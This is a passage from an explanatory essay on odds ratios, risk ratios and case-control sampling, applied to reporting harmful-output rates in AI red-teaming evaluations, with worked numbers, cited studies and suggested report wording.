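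The square root of the OR equals the RR when the two risks are equally far from 50%, for the reason given for Manski's limit. For example, with risks of 70% and 30%, the OR is 5.44, and its square root is 2.33, the same as the RR. In other cases, the error stays moderate if neither risk is close to 0% or 100%. According to VanderWeele's first letter on the subject, the square root is within a factor of 1.25 of the RR if both risks are between 20% and 80%, while the OR can be four times the RR. If both risks are between 10% and 90%, these factors are 1.67 and nine. VanderWeele suggests using the square root when the outcome prevalence is 20% or more. *Square root transformation of the odds ratio* (Iwasaki, 2022) is a Japanese translation of the letter.

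*Optimal approximate conversions of odds ratios and hazard ratios to risk ratios* (VanderWeele, 2020) proves that, for any range of risks centred on 50%, no conversion has a smaller worst-case error than the square root of the OR. This is plausible because, when the prevalence is unknown, the RR is between 1 and the OR, and the square root is exactly halfway between them on a log scale.

For rare events, the RR is near the OR end of that interval, so the square root is badly wrong. If the risks were 0.3% and 0.1%, the RR would be 3 and the OR 3.01, but the square root of the OR would be 1.73.

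Iwasaki tested how often each method's 95% interval contains the true RR, using 1,000 simulated studies for each pair of risks, with 100 people in each group:

| Baseline risk | Exposed risk | Interval for the OR contains the RR | Interval for the square root contains the RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 92% | 48% |
| 20% | 60% | 44% | 74% |
| 30% | 70% | 18% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.4% | 19% |

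For the red team's risks, shown in the second row, the square root of the OR does better than the OR itself, but its interval still misses the RR a quarter of the time and would do worse in a larger study. In the analyst's sample the interval runs from 2.1 to 2.9, which excludes 3. Iwasaki found that the square root's interval had good coverage when both risks were between 30% and 70%, but that neither method works for some combinations of risks, such as those in the last row.

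Even a crude range for the prevalence is therefore better than the square root of the odds ratio, because the analyst can see how wide the range of possible risk ratios is. VanderWeele intended the square-root conversion for readers who have neither the data nor the prevalence. It is also routinely used to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result, but Leppälä, in *E-value Formulae for the Odds Ratio*, calls it "convenient but wrong" for that purpose and derives an exact alternative.

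### When to abandon the retrospective sample

If the red team has already scored all 10,000 conversations, the analyst can calculate the RR directly as the ratio of the two risks, 60% and 20%. Sampling by outcome would still make sense if the exposure took a long time to code, but the analyst would then know both sampling fractions and should use them to estimate the RR.

To adjust for other features in a fully scored set, an analyst can fit a model for the logarithm of the risk instead of the log odds:

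ln(risk) = a + b × framed

Here a is ln(0.2) = −1.61 and b is ln(3) = 1.10, so e^b is the RR. The log-binomial model fits this equation while treating each outcome as a yes or no. Its weakness is that the equation can give risks above 100%. On the second red team's weakly guarded topics, the unframed risk was 60%, so the RR there can't exceed 1.67. Software fitting one RR to all the prompts can hit this limit and stop without an answer. In Zou's example of 172 patients with diabetes, the log-binomial model failed until Zou tried several starting values by hand.

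Zou's modified Poisson regression uses the same equation but treats the outcomes as counts, which have no upper limit. The estimates are sound, but counts vary more than yes-or-no outcomes, so the ordinary standard error is too large. In the red team's two-by-two table, the ordinary variance of ln(RR) is 1/3,000 + 1/1,000. A "robust" calculation, based on the actual spread of the data, corrects this by subtracting 1/5,000 for each group. In Zou's simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true RR between 94% and 97% of the time, even with only 100 people.

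Zou reanalysed a trial of a blood substitute for patients in shock and found that the estimated RR for death depended on the method. Modified Poisson regression gave 2.30 and the Mantel–Haenszel method gave 2.28, but converting the adjusted OR of 6.8 with Zhang and Yu's formula gave 3.31.

Either model can predict inaccurate risks. For the second red team, modified Poisson regression with a term for topic gives the correct overall RR of 1.86, but it predicts a risk of 97.5% for framed prompts on weakly guarded topics, where the true risk is 90%. Both models also need either the full data or weights. If they were fitted to the unweighted retrospective sample, they would give the ratio of row shares, 2.25.

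When harm is common, the retrospective design may not be worth using even if nobody has scored anything. Suppose the analyst labelled 350 random framed conversations and 350 random unframed ones, the same total of 700. About 210 of the framed and 70 of the unframed conversations would be harmful, and the 95% interval for the RR would be 2.4 to 3.8. At best, the retrospective sample gives an interval of 2.4 to 3.7, and that requires knowing the prevalence exactly.

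A team that can generate new outputs can decide in advance how accurate the RR should be. *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (Mendo, 2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly picks one of the two groups at random and draws an output from it until an output is harmful, then records which group that output came from. With the red team's risks, 60 / (60 + 20) = 75% of the recorded outputs would be framed, so the odds that a recorded output is framed would be 75 / 25 = 3, which is the RR. The procedure continues until it has recorded a set number of harmful outputs from each group, which guarantees the chosen accuracy whatever the risks are. *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2025) uses a pilot stage to keep the two groups' sample sizes near a chosen ratio, which would help if outputs from one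 group cost more.

According to Mendo's 2026 formula, keeping the typical error to 20% of the RR would take 170 to 180 pairs of outputs at the red team's risks of 60% and 20%. It would take about 34,000 pairs at risks of 0.3% and 0.1%, so a few hundred cases and controls, with a rough estimate of the prevalence, are a much better choice there.

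## What an evaluation report should state

An analyst who has recovered the risk ratio still has to decide whether to publish it, the odds ratio, or both. Some statisticians would publish only the risk ratio, and others only the odds ratio.

### The case against the odds ratio

King and Zeng suggest reporting the OR no more often than any other intermediate quantity in a calculation, because it is hardly ever what anyone wants to know. Authors would justify a range for the outcome prevalence in their methods section, then give an interval for the risk ratio or risk difference where the interval for the OR used to go. To illustrate, they replace an OR of 1.38 for smoking and lung cancer with a statement that smoking raises the risk by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. (The numbers must be placeholders. The RR always lies between 1 and the OR, so no prevalence could turn 1.38 into 2.5.)

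Another objection is that readers mistake the OR for a risk ratio (RR). *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with risks of 80% and 40%. The OR is 6, as it is for the red team, but the RR is 2 instead of 3, so someone who sees only the OR can't tell the two situations apart.

### The case for it

Defenders of the OR first cite its symmetry. Counting harmless outputs instead of harmful ones changes the red team's OR from 6 to its reciprocal, 1/6, but changes the RR from 3 to 0.5 rather than 1/3.

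The choice of outcome can even reverse a conclusion based on RRs. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) explains that if the OR shows a stronger effect in one group, it still will when the analyst switches to the opposite outcome, but the RR may not. In the second red team's prompts, role play multiplies the risk of a harmful output by 1.5 on weakly guarded topics and by 4 on well-guarded ones, so it seems to matter more on the well-guarded topics. But it multiplies the chance of a harmless output by 0.25 on weakly guarded topics and by 0.67 on well-guarded ones, so it seems to matter more on the weakly guarded topics. The OR is 6 in both sets for harmful outputs and 1/6 in both for harmless ones.

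The same thing can happen when a model improves. Suppose new safeguards cut the first red team's risks from 60% and 20% to 30% and 5%. The RR for harmful outputs doubles from 3 to 6, which suggests a greater weakness to role play, but the RR for harmless outputs moves from 0.5 to 0.74, which suggests a smaller one. Switching to the OR doesn't really resolve this, because the OR rises from 6 to 8.1 while the risk difference falls from 40 percentage points to 25.

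A second argument is that the RR can't exceed 1/p₀, where p₀ is the baseline risk. An RR of 3 from one model can't apply to another model with a baseline of 60%, since it would imply a risk of 180%. An OR of 6 would imply a risk of 90%, which is at least possible.

### Is the odds ratio portable?

In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) used the second argument to call for clinical trials to stop using the RR. They wanted a "portable" measure, one that stays the same in populations with different baseline risks. In their invented example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoke ten or more cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. When they kept those percentages fixed and raised the prevalence of cancer from 10% to 90%, the OR stayed at 2.42 but the RR fell from 2.24 to 1.11.

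An analysis of 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. Among trials with similar odds ratios, the risk ratio moved towards 1 as the outcome became more common.

Doi and colleagues wanted doctors to apply the OR to a patient's baseline risk and use the resulting risk, rather than interpret the OR directly. That risk can depend on whether the doctor starts with the OR or the RR. In a meta-analysis (a study that pools results from several trials) of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, the pooled OR for death from the cancer was 0.64 and the pooled RR was 0.75. Doi and colleagues calculated that doctors would need to treat 58 patients to prevent one death according to the OR, and 80 according to the RR. (They give the baseline risk as 10%, but these figures fit 5%.) The example doesn't show which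 number is right.

Xiao and colleagues objected that Doi's team had pooled trials of unrelated treatments. They instead tested whether the OR changes with baseline risk among trials of the same treatment, analyzing 40,243 meta-analyses separately. In nearly half of them, the correlation between the OR and baseline risk was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, meaning that ORs tended to be higher in trials with lower baseline risks.

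This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Some of the meta-analyses contained only three trials, and even with four, two unrelated rankings have a correlation stronger than 0.5 about 42% of the time. Noise can also make the correlation negative. The baseline odds are the denominator of the OR, so a control group that does badly by chance raises the baseline risk and lowers the OR, even if the treatment's true OR is constant.

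Doi's team replied in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) that misreading the OR is a trivial problem compared with the RR's lack of portability. In the critics' second response, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021 preprint), Xiao, Chu and colleagues had already raised the stronger objection that Doi's reasoning is circular. Fixing the two smoking percentages also fixes the OR, so the lung cancer example assumes what it is supposed to prove. One could just as easily hold the RR at 3, and the OR would then rise from 3 to 21 as the baseline risk went from 0.1% to 30%. Xiao, Chu and colleagues also found, in 20,198 meta-analyses, that the portability of both measures varied from one setting to another.

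*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on meta-analysis, repeats the part of Doi's argument that holds up, which is that an OR, unlike an RR, can stay the same across widely varying baseline risks. But this applies to a conditional OR, which compares people (or prompts) with the same values of the other features. The second red team's conditional OR is 6 on every topic, yet its overall OR is 3.45 when half the prompts are on weakly guarded topics and 4.6 when a tenth are. An overall OR from a plain two-by-two table may therefore not carry over to a different mix of prompts, even if the conditional OR does.

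Whether any measure stays constant depends on how the exposure works. Colnet and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. It multiplies the chance of survival by 5/6 whatever the baseline risk of death. Suppose role play worked in a similar way and turned half of all otherwise harmless responses into harmful ones:

| Baseline risk | Risk with role play | RR | OR | Ratio of harmless shares |
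|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 25.5 | 51 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 60% | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The OR is no more portable here than the RR, and in other data the RR is stable while the OR varies. Colnet and colleagues describe a blood pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline risk of 20%. The ORs were 0.60 and 0.55. In the red-teaming study by Ford and colleagues, switching from English to Spanish cut the attack success rates of Pixtral Large and GPT-5 by nearly the same proportion, but the ORs for the two models differed.

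Doi and colleagues give a good reason not to apply an RR to a model with a much higher baseline risk. They don't show that an OR can be safely applied to such a model, and nobody should assume it can for language models without testing it. Doi's team and Xiao's disagree much less about what readers need. Doi's team would convert the OR into risks before anyone interprets it, Xiao's would report how the effect varies with baseline risk, and both approaches require the baseline risk.

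A report on a retrospective sample should include the OR and the four counts behind it, but the OR should not be the headline result. If the analyst assumed a prevalence of 40% and someone later measures 25%, that person can recalculate the RR from the counts.

### Nine things to report

Each of these items prevents a particular mistake. The red team's own entries would take up less than a page.

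1. The unit of analysis, and how many attempts it includes. A unit might be a response, a conversation or an account. The two attack methods compared earlier had an OR of 4.1 per attempt but 10 per account with 100 attempts. Readers who don't know the unit may think that two such results conflict.

2. The base population and its dates. The red team would write "all 10,000 conversations from the exercise" and say when it took place. Otherwise, a reader might apply a ratio for deliberate attacks to everyday traffic. Giving the dates for cases and controls separately also shows whether the controls come from a later period, when the exposure may have been more common.

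3. The definition of harm, and who or what applied it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models complied between 31% and 52% of the time, with rates of 80% to 94% in some categories. Some of the prompts were ordinary questions, such as how to use a dating app. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Prompts like these raise the baseline risk, and with it the gap between the OR and the RR. The definition should also say what happens to borderline replies. In one set of responses that Bin Safi studied, decisions made after the labelling raised the share of replies that counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, but the share that counted as compliant barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. If an automated judge did the labelling, the report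 should give its error rates for each exposure group.

4. How the analyst drew the cases and controls, with the sampling fractions. The red-team analyst took 10% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. Without this information, someone will divide 75% by 33% and announce a risk ratio of 2.25. Readers also need to know whether the controls were all harmless, because controls drawn from all transcripts would give the RR directly.

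5. The exposure prevalence, which is 50% for the red team. It prevents readers from concluding that harm is rare in the exposed group because it is rare overall. If only 1% of conversations have the exposure, an overall rate of 0.65% is compatible with an exposed risk of 60%.

6. The estimated risk in each exposure group, with the source of any prevalence figure used to calculate it. For the red team these are 60% and 20%. If a report leaves them out, readers may combine its OR with a baseline from some other set of prompts.

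7. Whether the OR is meant as an approximate RR, and by how much it could exceed it. This is where the report states the rare event assumption. "Harm was rare" is too vague, since it doesn't say in which group or how rare. A limit on the inflation factor is better because readers can check it. If the red-team analyst knew only that at most half the conversations were harmful, the RR would be at least 2.5, so the OR could be up to 6/2.5 = 2.4 times the RR. With no limit on the prevalence, it could be up to 6 times the RR.

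8. Whether the OR is adjusted, and for what. The report should include the unadjusted figure too. Random intercepts for prompts or raters count as adjustment here. Readers who saw only the adjusted OR of 22 for Pixtral Large against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and not the crude 8.0, might well try to convert it with Claude's average risk, which would give the wrong RR.

9. An absolute risk or risk difference. Xiao and colleagues describe a treatment that raises a risk from one in a million to ten in a million. Both ratios are about 10, and neither shows that the increase is only nine in a million. They also give the opposite case, in which a risk goes from 96% to 99.5%. The OR is 8.29, although the risk has risen by only 3.5 percentage points. The format matters even to professionals. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat patients depended on the scale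 used to present the same benefit.

If space is short, the two risks in item 6 are the most useful part of the list to report, because readers can calculate the RR, the OR and the risk difference from them.

### Wording for three situations

When harm is rare in both groups, the analyst can use the OR as a risk ratio and say why. Take the everyday log of 1,000,000 conversations in which half have a role-play framing and the risks are 0.3% and 0.1%. A sample of 400 harmful and 400 harmless conversations would support this:

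> In 1,000,000 logged conversations from March, a harmful output was about 3 times as likely with a role-play framing as without one (odds ratio 3.0, 95% interval 2.2 to 4.0). The estimated risks were 0.3% and 0.1%, a difference of 2 per 1,000 conversations. These figures come from random samples of 400 harmful and 400 harmless conversations. Half of all conversations had the framing and about 0.2% were harmful, so the odds ratio exceeds the risk ratio by less than 1%.

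The last sentence lets readers verify the rare event assumption. Even if every harmful output came from the framed half, the framed risk would be only 0.4%.

When harm is common, the risks should come first. The red-team analyst, who knows that 40% of the conversations were harmful, could write:

> An estimated 60% of conversations with a role-play framing contained a harmful output, compared with 20% of those without one. A harmful output was 3.0 times as likely with the framing (95% interval 2.4 to 3.7), a difference of 40 percentage points. The estimates come from 400 harmful and 300 harmless conversations, weighted to match the exercise's overall harm rate of 40%. The odds ratio was 6.0 (4.3 to 8.3), which does not approximate the risk ratio because harm was common in both groups.

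The analyst could leave out the last two sentences if the counts appear in a table. Those sentences are worth keeping when earlier reports on the same model gave only odds ratios, because readers will want to compare the same measure across reports.

An unknown prevalence calls for more restraint:

> The odds of a harmful output were 6.0 times as high with a role-play framing as without one (95% interval 4.3 to 8.3). The share of all conversations that were harmful is unknown, so even ignoring sampling error, the risk ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 6 and the difference in risk anywhere from 0 to 42 percentage points. If between 30% and 50% of conversations were harmful, the risk ratio would be between 2.5 and 3.5.

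Including sampling error raises the upper limits to about 8.3 for the risk ratio and just under 50 points for the difference. When authors are unsure about the prevalence, King and Zeng recommend using the widest plausible range or showing how the results change with different assumptions, as the last sentence of the example does. A summary or title can still say that harmful outputs were more common with role play, because the direction doesn't depend on the prevalence.

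### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the red team's draft says that "role-play makes harmful output six times as likely". The most obvious error is the number, which should be three. Changing the claim to "role-play raises the odds of harmful output sixfold" would make the number correct, but many readers would still understand it as six times as likely.

"Makes" is also a problem because it implies that role play caused the difference. If the testers chose when to use role play, they may have saved it for requests that were likely to succeed anyway, and the requests would then explain some of the difference. "Makes" would be justified if the team had assigned the framing at random or run every request both ways. Finally, the sentence doesn't specify a population, so it seems to apply to anyone who role-plays with the model, including people writing stories.

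A better version is "In the red-team exercise, 60% of conversations with a role-play framing contained a harmful output, compared with 20% of those without one." It is longer, but it contains no ratio to misread. An accurate headline would be "Harmful outputs three times as common with role play in red-team tests."

### What existing guidance asks for

Medical researchers have a checklist called STROBE for reporting observational studies of this kind. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, publishes it as *The STROBE reporting guideline for writing up observational studies in epidemiology*. Several of its items match the nine above. A report of a case-control study should give the numbers in each exposure category, which for the red team are the 300, 100, 100 and 200 in the sample. It should also give unadjusted estimates and any adjusted ones, with their precision,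 and explain which confounders were adjusted for and why.

STROBE's recommendation on absolute risk is more tentative. Item 16c recommends that authors consider translating relative risks into absolute risks for a meaningful time period, if relevant. For a chatbot, this might be the expected number of harmful outputs per month. The guidance in *16c. Main results* explains that whether a case-control odds ratio estimates a risk ratio or a rate ratio depends on how the researchers sampled cases and controls. When all the controls are people without the disease, it also depends on how common the disease is, but the item doesn't require authors to state this.

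Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for AI red teaming, which deal with an earlier stage, the measurement of success rates. Researchers should define what they are measuring, for example what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks are meant to achieve and under what conditions. They should compare only comparable quantities, so they shouldn't compare a success rate from one attempt with a rate from 392. They should check that complying with each prompt would be harmful. And they should report how well the judge performs separately for each target model and attack method, so that readers can see whether differences in the judge's errors explain a difference in success rates.

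Bin Safi proposes a minimum of eight disclosures for any jailbreak rate, several of which would also improve a retrospective study. They include the exact grader, the full text of its rubric, how it labels replies that neither refuse nor deliver anything harmful, the number of responses it put in each class, and the compliance rate alongside the non-refusal rate. The class counts are especially useful for choosing cases, since a grader that has labelled 330 responses as evasive and only 9 as compliant has probably missed some harmful ones. Bin Safi's paper meets seven of the eight requirements and falls short on the eighth only because the developers of two graders don't disclose the models' sizes.

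None of the three lists has an item for stating the rare event assumption. This is understandable in the two AI lists, because they cover success rates, which are already risks and don't need the assumption. The omission matters when an analyst samples transcripts by outcome or publishes only the coefficients of a logistic regression. It is more serious in STROBE, which is written for studies that sample by outcome, especially since none of the studies in Knol's survey that relied on the assumption discussed it. An evaluation team that already follows one of these lists could fix this by adding item 7, which takes one sentence.
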